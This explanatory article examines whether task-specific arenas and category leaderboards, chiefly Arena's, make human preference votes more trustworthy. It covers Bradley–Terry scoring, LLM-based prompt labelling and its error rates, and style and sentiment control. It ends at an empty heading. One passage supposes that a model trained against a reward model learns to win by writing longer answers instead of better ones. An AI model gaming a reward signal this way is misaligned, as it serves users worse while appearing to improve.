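# Task-specific arenas and category leaderboards: does narrowing by task make human preference votes more trustworthy?

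## What is a task-specific arena, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An arena is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor types a prompt (a question or an instruction), two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. The site turns many votes into a public ranking. The best-known site is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. AI laboratories consult its rankings before releasing a model and also use votes of this kind to train models.

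A task-specific arena runs the same procedure for a single kind of work, such as building web pages, searching the web or answering questions about an image. A category leaderboard does something similar with less effort by counting only a general arena's votes on, say, math prompts.

Task-specific arenas and category leaderboards are both meant to address a problem with overall rankings, which pool largely unrelated votes. A vote on a calculus exercise, a vote on a limerick and a vote on the reply to "Hello" all count towards the same score. When Arena added a category for creative writing, it warned that a high overall rank does not mean a model will do well in every situation. It also acknowledged that style strongly affects the ranking, since voters may favour a model for adding more detail or using heavy formatting. Style-driven voting means preferring an answer for its length, layout,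 tone or number of citations, whatever the quality of its content. One might hope it is less common among people who need working code or a correct sum.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one that best fits their needs, and the site then reveals the models' names. Two rules in Arena's *FAQ* limit the influence of reputation. Only votes made before the names appear count toward the rankings, and the site draws new models after every vote, even within the same chat. Users can also choose two named models to compare side by side, but Arena keeps those votes for research and excludes them from the leaderboard.

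*Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 conference poster by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, illustrates a battle with screenshots. A user asks a question and gets two answers. Answer A misinterprets the question, while the poster's caption describes answer B as "Correct, well organized". The user votes for B, but the vote does not record which quality decided it. That does no harm here, because B had both. If the well-organized answer had been wrong, however, a vote for its organization would have looked the same as a vote for correctness.

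### From votes to a score

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

A's probability of winning is one half when the two strengths are equal, and it approaches 1 as a − b grows. It depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change it. The difference is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

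Arena can't observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by logistic regression, choosing the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. (Specifically, it minimises the sum of −log p over all votes, where p is the probability that the formula gave to the vote's outcome.) A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's estimate more than a win over a weak one, and two models' scores can be compared even if they never faced each other.

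The formula has no term for the prompt or for the answer's truth or length, so "strength" means a tendency to win votes for any reason. Arena says it chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because extra features are easy to add. Its style control uses this to add measured differences in style to the regression, alongside the models being compared.

To get an Arena score, Arena multiplies a strength by 400 and adds 1,000, so that the numbers look like chess ratings. In chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that convention a lead of 100 points gives

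P = 1/(1+10^(-100/400)) ≈ 0.64

so a model at 1,400 should win about 64 of every 100 battles against a model at 1,300, and lose the other 36. A lead of 20 points is worth 53%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss in everyday use. (The convention matters. Arena's description of the rescaling does not specify a base for the logarithm, and with natural logarithms a 100-point lead would come to only 56%.)

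### From votes to training data

Preference data consists of records of a prompt, two answers and the preferred answer. Besides using these records for ranking, a laboratory can train a model on them in two stages.

In the first stage it trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the scores of two individual answers where the strengths of two models stood before:

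P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1/(1+exp(-(r₁-r₂)))

Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. In the second stage, another model answers a large number of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Training then makes that model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Because no human needs to read these answers, a limited number of votes can influence how the model responds to prompts that no voter saw.

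Arena takes part in this by sharing some of its users' feedback with model developers, which it discloses to users. In June 2025 the company, then named LMArena, told them that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". In October 2026 Arena described a training method for image generators that combined 5 million of its own votes with explicit scoring rubrics, and reported that the method raised the model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard. This is decent evidence that training on votes, with some help from rubrics, produces a model that wins votes. It is much weaker evidence that the images got better by any other standard, because Arena's users supplied both the training votes and the votes that determined the ranking.

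A preference for style does more damage here than on a leaderboard. Suppose (the number is invented) that doubling an answer's length adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning, whatever the answer contains. On a leaderboard, a model whose answers are twice as long as those of an equally good rival would then win 57% of their battles and gain about 52 points on the Elo scale. This distortion is real but limited, because equally wordy models gain nothing on each other and an analyst who has measured the effect can subtract it.

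If a reward model trained on the same votes learns the 0.3 bonus for length, the model being trained against it can get that bonus on every prompt by writing more. Doubling the length is easier than proving more theorems correctly, so training may well increase length first. If the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the range that voters saw, the answers can double again. Everyone who later uses the trained model gets the long answers, including people who never voted and would not have voted that way. A developer can subtract the effect of style from a reward model too, but has to do it before the training run and for every feature that matters.

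Some of what gets called style is useful, such as a clear layout that makes an answer easier to read. LMArena has also defended human preferences as essential to building better AI precisely because they are subjective and varied. The worry is how much correctness voters unknowingly give up for an attractive answer. Laboratories do tune models to please voters. Willison (2025) quoted an LMArena statement from April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The statement leaves unclear whether the customisation worked through style or substance.

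Arena's business has grown out of this demand. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley, and LMSYS, the research collective behind it, moved it to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in spring 2025, when it had just over 3 million votes, began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms that September, and changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. The laboratories whose models it ranks are also its customers, and LMArena (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes since May 2025 across text, vision, web development, search, video and images. At the end of June 2026, *$100M in eight months*,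 by the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported totals of 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, over 10 million visitors a month, and annualised revenue of $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) added that he acknowledged this income depends on usage and does not recur automatically. On 8 October 2026 Arena announced a further $200 million of investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, reported the company's claim of tens of millions of visitors a month. All these figures come from the company. Its June totals work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations end without a vote.

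### Two ways to narrow the votes

A filter changes which votes count. Arena labels prompts by category and computes the math leaderboard by running its regression only on battles with the math label. In the 2024 poster by Chiang and colleagues, the coding filter kept 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%. The people who cast those votes saw the ordinary chat page and the ordinary models, and had no particular reason to think of themselves as judges of code. Filtering changes the mix of voters somewhat, because people who ask for code are not a random sample of visitors, but it cannot change what they saw or did before voting.

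(Arena's list of categories is a mixed bag, which can confuse matters. It has included battles without refusals, conversations of several turns, and style control. The last of these is an adjustment to the regression and has nothing to do with the task.)

A separate arena changes much more. In November 2025 LMArena opened Code Arena, where models build whole web apps and debug them as they go, instead of writing a block of code in one pass. Voters there can try the app itself. In a vision arena the user supplies an image, and in a search arena the models look things up on the web. By 2026 Arena ran separate leaderboards for web development, vision, documents, search and multi-step work by AI agents, as well as several for making images and video. Each needs models that can do the task, so the models compared differ from those in text chat. The voters and their expectations probably differ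 too. For example, someone who wants a working booking form has a reason to test it.

LMArena computes all the leaderboards on its site with an open-source package it released, so the arithmetic is much the same for each. A difference between two leaderboards must therefore come mainly from the votes, or from whether LMArena applied style control.

This makes the two kinds of narrowing useful for different things. Suppose style counts for less in a web development arena than in general chat. The cause could be the task, voters' ability to click through the result, or a larger share of programmers among the voters, and the comparison alone can't show which. A filter holds the interface fixed, so it isolates the effect of the prompts better. But it is also the weaker remedy, because it doesn't change how people vote. If chat users vote on code without running it, a coding leaderboard filtered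 from their votes has the same flaw.

### Three claims about narrower votes

People who call a narrower leaderboard "better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to support is that a narrower ranking is more informative about a particular use. In Arena's analysis of its categories, OpenAI's o1-mini did significantly better on math and hard prompts but struggled with creative writing, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro excelled at creative writing but had a notable weakness in coding. A novelist or programmer relying on the overall ranking would have missed these differences. The gain looks modest, though, because Arena also found that the category rankings resembled each other fairly closely, with differences "on the smaller side, although not insignificant".

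Another claim is that style influences the narrower votes less. One can test this by comparing style coefficients, which estimate how features such as length affect the log-odds of winning a vote. But a coefficient can fall either because voters judge carefully or because many of them are guessing. If half the voters on difficult proofs can't tell which proof is right and pick at random, their votes shrink every estimated effect, including those of style and correctness.

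The remaining claim is that the narrower votes are more accurate, meaning that they go to the correct answer more often. Votes alone cannot establish this without an outside check, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or an expert reviewer. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Arena "isn’t about whether a model produces a factually correct answer". In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference, which it would have had little reason to build if the votes already captured accuracy.

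In ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Votes on poems can be very informative about poetry even though style decides most of them, as it should, and a poem has no right answer against which to judge accuracy. Voters on a coding prompt may ignore bullet points entirely and still choose the program with a bug. If both programs work, the vote may go to the one with the neater explanation, so style decides the vote without misleading anyone. Someone who only wants to pick a model for a job may need only the first claim to be true. A laboratory that trains on the votes needs the claim about accuracy to be true wherever a question has a right answer, because training pushes the model toward whatever voters took to be right.

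## How are prompts sorted into hard, coding, math and long-query leaderboards?

Arena assigns category labels after users have voted, using a script or a language model that processes the text of each battle. A prompt can have several labels or none. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, hard prompts made up 37% of new prompts, coding 26%, long queries 13% and math 7%. With instruction following (21%), creative writing (12%) and multi-turn conversations (18%), the shares add up to 134%, so the categories overlap a good deal.

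### The four rules

According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, a prompt counts as a long query if it is longer than 500 tokens, which was true of about 10% of prompts at the time. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 500 tokens is somewhat under 400 English words.) The rule groups prompts by length regardless of the task, so a pasted contract with a request to summarise it can be in the same category as two hundred lines of broken code.

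Arena also identifies coding prompts without a language model, using a script that looks for code blocks in the prompt and the answers, names and keywords of programming languages, and commands. The category therefore covers anything involving code, from a one-line question about an error message to a request for a whole website. In October 2025 Arena removed prompts that the first version had included only because they resembled code, such as text full of markdown (the typed symbols that produce headings and bold type). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says the new rule also applies to old votes, so the category is now smaller and more accurate than the one earlier analyses used.

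For math, a language model checks the prompt against a short list. The prompt should

- require the active use of mathematical concepts,
- involve calculation, algebra or geometry,
- pose a clear, well-defined and objective problem, and
- test at least one mathematical skill.

"Explain what a derivative is" fails, while a request to differentiate a particular polynomial passes. A prompt has to satisfy "enough" of the items, so the threshold is partly up to the model.

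The hard-prompt rule is the most elaborate. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, set out seven criteria:

- Specificity: the prompt asks for a specific output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more specific fields.
- Complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables.
- Problem-solving: it requires the model to work actively on a problem.
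- Creativity: it calls for some creativity in the approach.
- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically accurate.
- Real-world application: it relates to some use in the real world.

A prompt earns one point for each criterion it meets, and the total is its hardness score. Prompts with six or seven points make up the hard category, a threshold also given in *Introducing Hard Prompts*, the copy of the post on Arena's current site. In May 2024 Li and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct apply the criteria to more than 1 million prompts, and about 20% scored six or higher. Specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common criteria, while problem-solving and complexity were relatively rare. The language model only selects the prompts, and users' votes still determine how the AI models rank.

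### What the hardness score catches and misses

Li and colleagues published ten example prompts with their labels. One asks for the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line, step by step and with a detailed explanation. It meets every criterion except creativity, so it scores six and counts as hard. The score is reasonable in that the request is technical and has several steps, any of which an answer can get wrong. But the integral is a standard textbook result (the square root of π) with plenty of worked solutions. The score measures what a prompt requires, which is related to how often models fail at it but isn't the same.

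Another example asks for ten different sentences that end with the word "apple". It scores three points, for specificity, creativity and real-world application, which is far too low for the hard category. Yet the constraint is strict, because a single careless sentence breaks it. Answers are also very easy to judge, since a voter only has to read the last word of each sentence, whereas checking the integral takes some calculus. The apple prompt may well be the better one to keep if the aim is to find votes that follow correctness.

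Almost every prompt seems to earn one of the seven points, the one for real-world application. Of the ten examples, only "hello" fails to earn it, while "What is cake" and the integral both do. So in practice the rule is probably closer to requiring five of the other six points.

There is some evidence that the score is useful. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), in which the same group developed the method, drew 50 prompts at each score from zero to seven and compared pairs of models on them, such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. It reported that the win rates separated the models more clearly as the score rose. However, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so the result supports the idea that high-scoring prompts bring out differences a strong language model can detect, but leaves open whether ordinary voters detect them.

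### Labelling two million prompts

Nobody can label prompts by hand at this scale, and a strong language model is expensive. The same paper put the cost of scoring 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo at about $500. At the price it gives for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the bill would be about $45, and the paper's benchmark improved by a similar amount with either labeller. Arena's procedure, which it calls Label Bench, uses strong models to check a cheap one:

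1. Arena drafts a definition of the category, turns it into instructions for a language model and tests these extensively by hand.
2. It draws a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles and has one or more strong models label them. A manual check can follow. These labels serve as the reference.
3. It gives the job to a smaller open model, without letting that model write out its reasoning, which saves time. Arena compares the results with the reference labels and adjusts the set-up until they mostly agree.
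4. The best combination of model and instructions labels the whole dataset.

### How often the labels are wrong

Arena reported that its cheap labeller for the creative-writing category, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, agreed with the reference on 96.1% of all prompts (accuracy). Of the prompts it labelled as creative writing, 66.7% belonged in the category (precision). It caught 96.6% of the prompts that belonged (recall).

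Together, the three numbers reveal how common creative writing was in the sample. Let B be the number of prompts that belong, out of 1,000. The labeller finds 0.966B of them. Since these are only 66.7% of everything it labels, it labels 0.966B/0.667 = 1.448B prompts in all, of which 0.482B are wrong. It also misses 0.034B. An accuracy of 96.1% allows 39 errors in 1,000, so

0.482B + 0.034B = 39, which gives B ≈ 76.

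So about 76 prompts belong in the creative writing category, but the labeller puts 109 there, 36 of them wrongly. By Arena's own standard, a third of the battles on such a leaderboard would not be about creative writing. The accuracy figure looks good mainly because creative writing is rare. A labeller that never applied the label would have scored 92.4%.

In 2025 LMArena ran a new check with four strong models as the reference (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.5), counting a prompt as belonging if at least two of them said so. On the strength of it, LMArena replaced Llama-3-70B-Instruct with DeepSeek-V3 as the labeller. The same arithmetic turns the published rates into these counts per 1,000 prompts, give or take one for rounding:

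| Category and labeller | Belong | Get the label | Labelled wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, Llama 3.1 (earlier check) | 76 | 109 | 36 | 3 |
| Creative writing, DeepSeek-V3 | 113 | 111 | 14 | 16 |
| Math, DeepSeek-V3 | 113 | 122 | 20 | 12 |
| Instruction following, DeepSeek-V3 | 181 | 143 | 16 | 55 |
| Hard prompts, DeepSeek-V3 | 411 | 311 | 65 | 165 |

The labeller identifies math prompts fairly well, with 83% precision and 90% recall. It does much worse on hard prompts, where about one in five of the prompts it labels doesn't belong and it misses 40% of those that do. This isn't very surprising, because the category depends on seven separate judgments and a cut-off, and changing one judgment can move a prompt across that cut-off, from five points to six.

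"Wrong" in this table means that the cheap model disagreed with the expensive ones. The 2025 figures don't use human labels as the reference, and the choice of reference matters. A Llama labeller's precision on creative writing was 67% in the first check and 84% in the second, though the Llama version and the sample also changed. Two–two splits count as belonging to the category, so some of the 165 missed hard prompts are probably borderline.

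Battles wrongly included in a category pull its ranking towards the overall one. If a model wins 60% of its battles on hard prompts and 50% elsewhere, a hard-prompt leaderboard in which 21% of the battles don't belong will show it winning about 58%, which is a tolerable error. Missed prompts mostly just reduce the number of votes, but if the labeller tends to miss one type of prompt, the leaderboard measures a narrower kind of difficulty than its name suggests.

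### Categories that shift over time

The hard category grew from about 20% of prompts in May 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, partly because the labeller changed. On the 2025 sample, the old labeller would have marked about 259 prompts in 1,000 as hard, while the new one marks 311, a fifth more. That change alone would have raised the share from 20% to about 24%, so most of the growth presumably reflects a change in what people ask. Arena had already seen the share of hard prompts rise, with increases during the school year that it linked to homework.

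The instruction-following category shrank instead. On the same prompts, the new labeller applies this label about half as often as the old one (143 times in 1,000 against 284), and LMArena attributes most of the category's decline to the switch. Any comparison of instruction-following leaderboards from before and after the switch would therefore partly reflect the change of labeller.

Arena has also changed where its votes come from. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting these votes. They are cast mid-conversation and come disproportionately from longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following, so those categories now get more of their votes from people who did not set out to compare models. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on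 the left, and that models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the chat came from a model by the same developer. It added terms for both effects to its regression.

In November 2025 LMArena added narrower leaderboards, eight for occupational fields and one for expert prompts. Expert prompts make up only 5.5% of the total. When Arena later designed categories for its web development arena, it required each one to have enough examples for a reliable ranking and to cover a meaningfully different kind of task, but it allowed categories to overlap.

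### What a label leaves out

Apart from coding, these labels depend only on the prompt. They carry no information about the voter, who may have written a hard prompt with or without knowing the subject. A student who pastes in a homework problem and a lecturer who tests a model on the same problem cast votes of equal weight on the math leaderboard. The labels also don't depend on whether either answer was correct.

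Coding is a partial exception because the script also looks for code blocks in the answers. A question about renaming a folder of photos might enter the category because one model replied with a code block, where another might have described the menus. Membership would then depend slightly on how an answer looks, which complicates using the category to study style. It is unclear how often this happens.

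Even a math label doesn't guarantee a question with a checkable answer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied the dataset of 135,634 votes on 53 models that LMArena released in 2025. They took 8,035 prompts with the math label and had GPT-5.2 remove those that were ambiguous or had no definite answer. Only 2,773 remained, or 35%. That is surprisingly low given the labeller's 83% precision, since Arena's checklist includes a "clear, well-defined and objective problem". This is probably because a prompt can pass on the other items, and because some math prompts, such as requests for proofs, have no single result to check.

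Jung and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the answers, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed. Only one answer was correct in 23% of these battles, and users voted for it in 74% of those cases. Both answers were correct in 67% of the battles, and users still picked a winner in 56% of those cases. The two models can be wrong, although requiring them to agree should remove many mistakes. Battles with this label therefore include some where correctness could affect the vote, and often does, but a good part of the voting on a math leaderboard depends on something else.

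### How far the rankings differ

Sorting prompts into categories would matter little if every category ranked models the same way. Arena found that the category rankings were fairly similar, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.8, for example, means that two rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The rankings for coding, math and hard prompts were more similar to each other than to the creative writing ranking, and the overall ranking was closest to the one for instruction following.

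Some of this agreement is expected because the categories share votes. A request to debug a program can count as both coding and hard, so the same vote counts toward both leaderboards and the overall one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to combine rankings from separate tasks, could not treat Arena's categories as separate for this reason. A correlation over a long list of models also includes many pairs that no sensible ranking would reverse, such as a leading model and a very small one, so it can stay high even when the order near the top changes a good deal.

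Some models' standings change when only hard prompts are counted. When the hard category opened, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had performed about as well as an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall, fell sharply, and Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Jung and colleagues found larger differences by dividing the prompts into narrower groups. They had a language model summarise each prompt, grouped the summaries by meaning into 400 clusters, and sorted the clusters into 53 topics. For each topic, they ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with the overall ranking, using Spearman's correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The correlation was over 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for web front-ends (the part of a site that users see), and 0.60 for data processing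 and analysis.

In data processing, three of the eight Claude models in the dataset reached the top five, though none was in the overall top 20. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in math, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It was also fourth in accuracy on the problems with definite answers, so its math ranking reflected a real strength that its overall ranking did not show.

The low correlations may overstate the differences between topics, because a ranking based on a small topic is noisy and would differ from the overall ranking even if every model were equally good at everything. Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates to limit this, but a plain win rate, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, doesn't account for which opponents a model faced. Programming and software development make up about 30% of the dataset, and a single coding label averages over topics such as servers and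 web front-ends, whose rankings relate to the overall ranking quite differently. One of the ten practitioners who tried the researchers' tool for building custom rankings had this problem with broad categories, which looked relevant but included subcategories unrelated to the practitioner's job.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, avoided filtering altogether. They kept all the votes on ten models from the same dataset, leaving out ties, and let each model's strength depend on the prompt's labels:

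strength of model i on a prompt = βᵢ₀ + βᵢ₁x₁ + … + βᵢ₁₀x₁₀

Each x is 1 if the prompt has the corresponding label and 0 otherwise. The ten labels are code, math, creative writing and the seven hardness criteria. The method separates the effects of labels that usually occur together, assuming that these effects add up.

Many of the resulting differences in rank were too uncertain to rely on. Qwen-Max came first in math, but its 95% confidence interval ran from first to seventh. Other differences were clearer. Grok-4 ranked first on prompts labelled only for specificity, with an interval that contained no other rank, but ninth on prompts labelled only for problem-solving, with an interval from sixth to tenth. These ranks are partly extrapolations, because prompts with a single label are unusual, but they suggest a problem with the hardness score. It adds up seven criteria as though they were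 interchangeable, when at least one model seems to be strong on one and weak on another.

Rankings also varied between combinations of labels. For a complex coding task with five of the hardness criteria, Qwen-Max ranked second and Grok-4 last. For a creative task, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth. The coding task would need to meet one more criterion to reach the hard leaderboard. It lacks creativity and specificity, two of the criteria on which Grok-4 came first.

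## Does style sway votes less on hard, coding, math and long prompts?

A model's ability seems to count for more in votes on technical prompts than in casual chat. That doesn't mean style counts for less. The evidence on style is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. For long prompts, there is hardly any evidence. Most of what follows relies on an adjustment called style control.

### How style control works

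LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024 to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested.

Style control starts from the Bradley–Terry log-odds, a − b, and adds a term for each measured difference in style:

log-odds(A beats B) = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

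The z terms measure how the two answers in a battle differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The γ terms are the four style coefficients, which are the same for every battle. The regression estimates these coefficients together with each model's strength.

This works because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, and A's answer is the longer one in 600 of those battles. If A wins more often in the 600 than in the other 400, its strength can't be the reason, because the difference in strength, a − b, is the same in every battle. The regression therefore attributes the difference in win rate to length. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, the estimate of length's effect would have to come from other pairs of models.

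LMSYS defines each style feature as a relative difference, where f is the answer's token count or its number of lists, headers or bold passages:

z = normalise((f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B))

Dividing by the combined length makes the feature depend on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. A 20-token gap gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. An answer twice as long as the other always gives one third before the normalising step.

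LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with the formatting features alone and with length alone. It obtained these coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the style feature that affects votes most. Adding it to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists from a moderate 0.111 to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes part of length's effect.

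### What one unit means

If A has a one-unit advantage in length and the models are otherwise even, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-0.249)) ≈ 0.56

so A wins 56 of 100 battles instead of 50. This is worth about 43 points of Arena score. A one-unit advantage in all four features at once comes to 0.323, or 58%.

One unit is one standard deviation of the relative difference across all battles, a fairly typical gap between two answers. The word "normalise" in the formula leaves some room for doubt, but *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated ten models with a copy of Arena's method and standardised each relative difference this way. A unit also can't be a raw fraction of 1, because B's answer would then have to be empty. The formula in *RSI Arena* multiplies the model strengths by the natural logarithm of 10 but not the style terms, which confirms that style coefficients are in natural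 log-odds and that a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

The standard deviation determines how much longer an answer must be to gain one unit, but LMSYS doesn't report it in its post. If the standard deviation were 0.2, one unit would mean an answer 1.5 times as long as its rival. At one third, the answer would be twice as long, and at one half, three times as long.

Comparing categories fairly requires putting their length coefficients on one scale. In an example with invented standard deviations, the coefficient is 0.249 in both casual chat and math, but the standard deviation of the length difference is one third in chat and 0.2 in math, where answers to the same problem are more alike. Doubling an answer's length would then add 0.249 to its log-odds of winning in chat and 0.415 in math, so voters would reward extra length more in math despite the identical coefficients.

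The coefficients also vary between arenas. RSI Arena's voters were visitors to a conference and its website, and the models were ten assistants that AI agents had trained from the same base model. Huang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second. The list coefficients were 0.294 and 0.222, both many times LMSYS's figure. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, so the intervals are wide (−0.036 to 0.370 for length in the first round) and much of the variation could be chance. Still, we shouldn't assume that the length coefficient of 0.249 holds in every arena.

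### Ranks with and without style control

If style swayed votes less on hard prompts, then removing its estimated effect should reorder the hard-prompt leaderboard less than the overall one. LMSYS published both leaderboards before and after the adjustment:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
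| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

GPT-4o-mini fell further on hard prompts than overall, contrary to the prediction, while Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell less far. The nineteen models that appear in both tables moved an average of 2.7 places overall and 2.3 on hard prompts. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is slight and therefore weak evidence.

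A change in rank is a poor measure of how much voters care about style, because it also depends on other things, including how far a model's style differs from its rivals'. Adjusting for style lowers a model's estimated strength by roughly the style coefficient times the model's average advantage in style. If every model writes long, structured answers to hard prompts, these advantages shrink and the ranks move less, even if voters reward length as much as before.

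How far a model falls in rank also depends on how close the scores are. A model whose answers average half a unit longer than its opponents' loses about 22 points when the length coefficient is 0.249. That may drop it eight places where scores are tightly grouped, but a model with a clear lead keeps its rank. The top model in both of LMSYS's tables, chatgpt-4o-latest, stayed first after every adjustment, but style may have influenced votes for it as much as votes for other models.

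Ties make the ranks even harder to interpret. After the adjustment, seven models share 7th place on hard prompts, probably because fewer votes leave more scores too close to separate. GPT-4o-mini drops from 4th to 7th on hard prompts if LMSYS controls for either length or formatting alone, and to 11th if it controls for both.

A coefficient avoids these problems because it estimates the effect of a given difference in style on the vote itself. Random voting still shrinks every coefficient, but it would also shrink the differences between model strengths, so those differences can be used to check for it.

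### Llama 3 and the friendly tone

A few months before style control existed, LMSYS studied Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose success seemed to depend on the kind of prompt. The model had climbed quickly to the top of Arena's English leaderboard in April 2024. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that it won between 48% and 51% of its decisive votes against each of five leading models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Repeated prompts and a few very active voters did not explain its success. Removing the duplicates (about 9% of prompts) hardly changed these figures, and giving every voter equal weight moved its win rate against all opponents only from 54.1% to 54.3%.

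Llama 3 did best on brainstorming and writing and worst on closed-ended technical tasks such as math and translation. LMSYS also used the seven hardness criteria to score 1,000 battles between Llama 3 and the top three models. As the score rose, Llama 3's win rate fell from what LMSYS called "a high 50%" to "a low 40%", which could mean from 50% to 40% or from the high fifties to the low forties. In a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data where the win rate differs most, the first split was on specificity. Llama 3 won about 60% of its battles on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel, and did much worse on logic puzzles and word problems.

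LMSYS found that Llama 3's answers were more excited, positive, friendly and conversational than its opponents'. It counted an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark and had GPT-3.5 rate the other traits from 1 to 5. All four traits appeared more often in battles that Llama 3 won than in those it lost, but the difference was small, especially for positivity and friendliness. This is weak evidence that Llama 3's tone won votes from people who wanted a story but not from people who wanted an answer.

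A single vote can be hard to interpret. In one published battle, the user asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that begin with "a" or "t". Llama 3 opened with "What an intriguing inquiry!", addressed the user as "Adept Thinker", and then gave an explanation with eight words that broke the rule. GPT-4 Turbo went straight to an explanation with fourteen such words. The user voted for Llama 3, either because it followed the instruction more closely or because it was more fun.

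A simpler explanation for Llama 3's fall on hard prompts is that the model was worse at math than its rivals and better at stories. A model with no stylistic appeal could show the same pattern. To test whether style matters less on hard prompts, LMSYS would have needed to compare the effect of tone on easy and hard prompts, but it measured tone only across all of Llama 3's battles. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about style, though it is good evidence that models' relative strengths change with difficulty.

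In 2025 Arena introduced "sentiment control", which adds the number of emojis and a tone label to the original style features in its regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gives each model's side of the conversation one of five labels, from very negative to very positive, and is told to ignore what the user wrote and how cheerful the subject is. With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for voters dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left out the formatting features.

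Arena also published raw win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's likely explanation is that some users ask for abuse ("Roast me"), so an answer that plays along deserves to win. For those prompts, tone is part of the task. The win rates also don't account for which model wrote each answer, so a strong model that is also cheerful inflates the apparent reward for cheerfulness. Arena said it would extend sentiment control to all its categories, but this analysis pools them. Arena suggested that voters may find neutral answers unhelpful "especially in creative or open-ended tasks", but didn't test this.

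### Estimates by task

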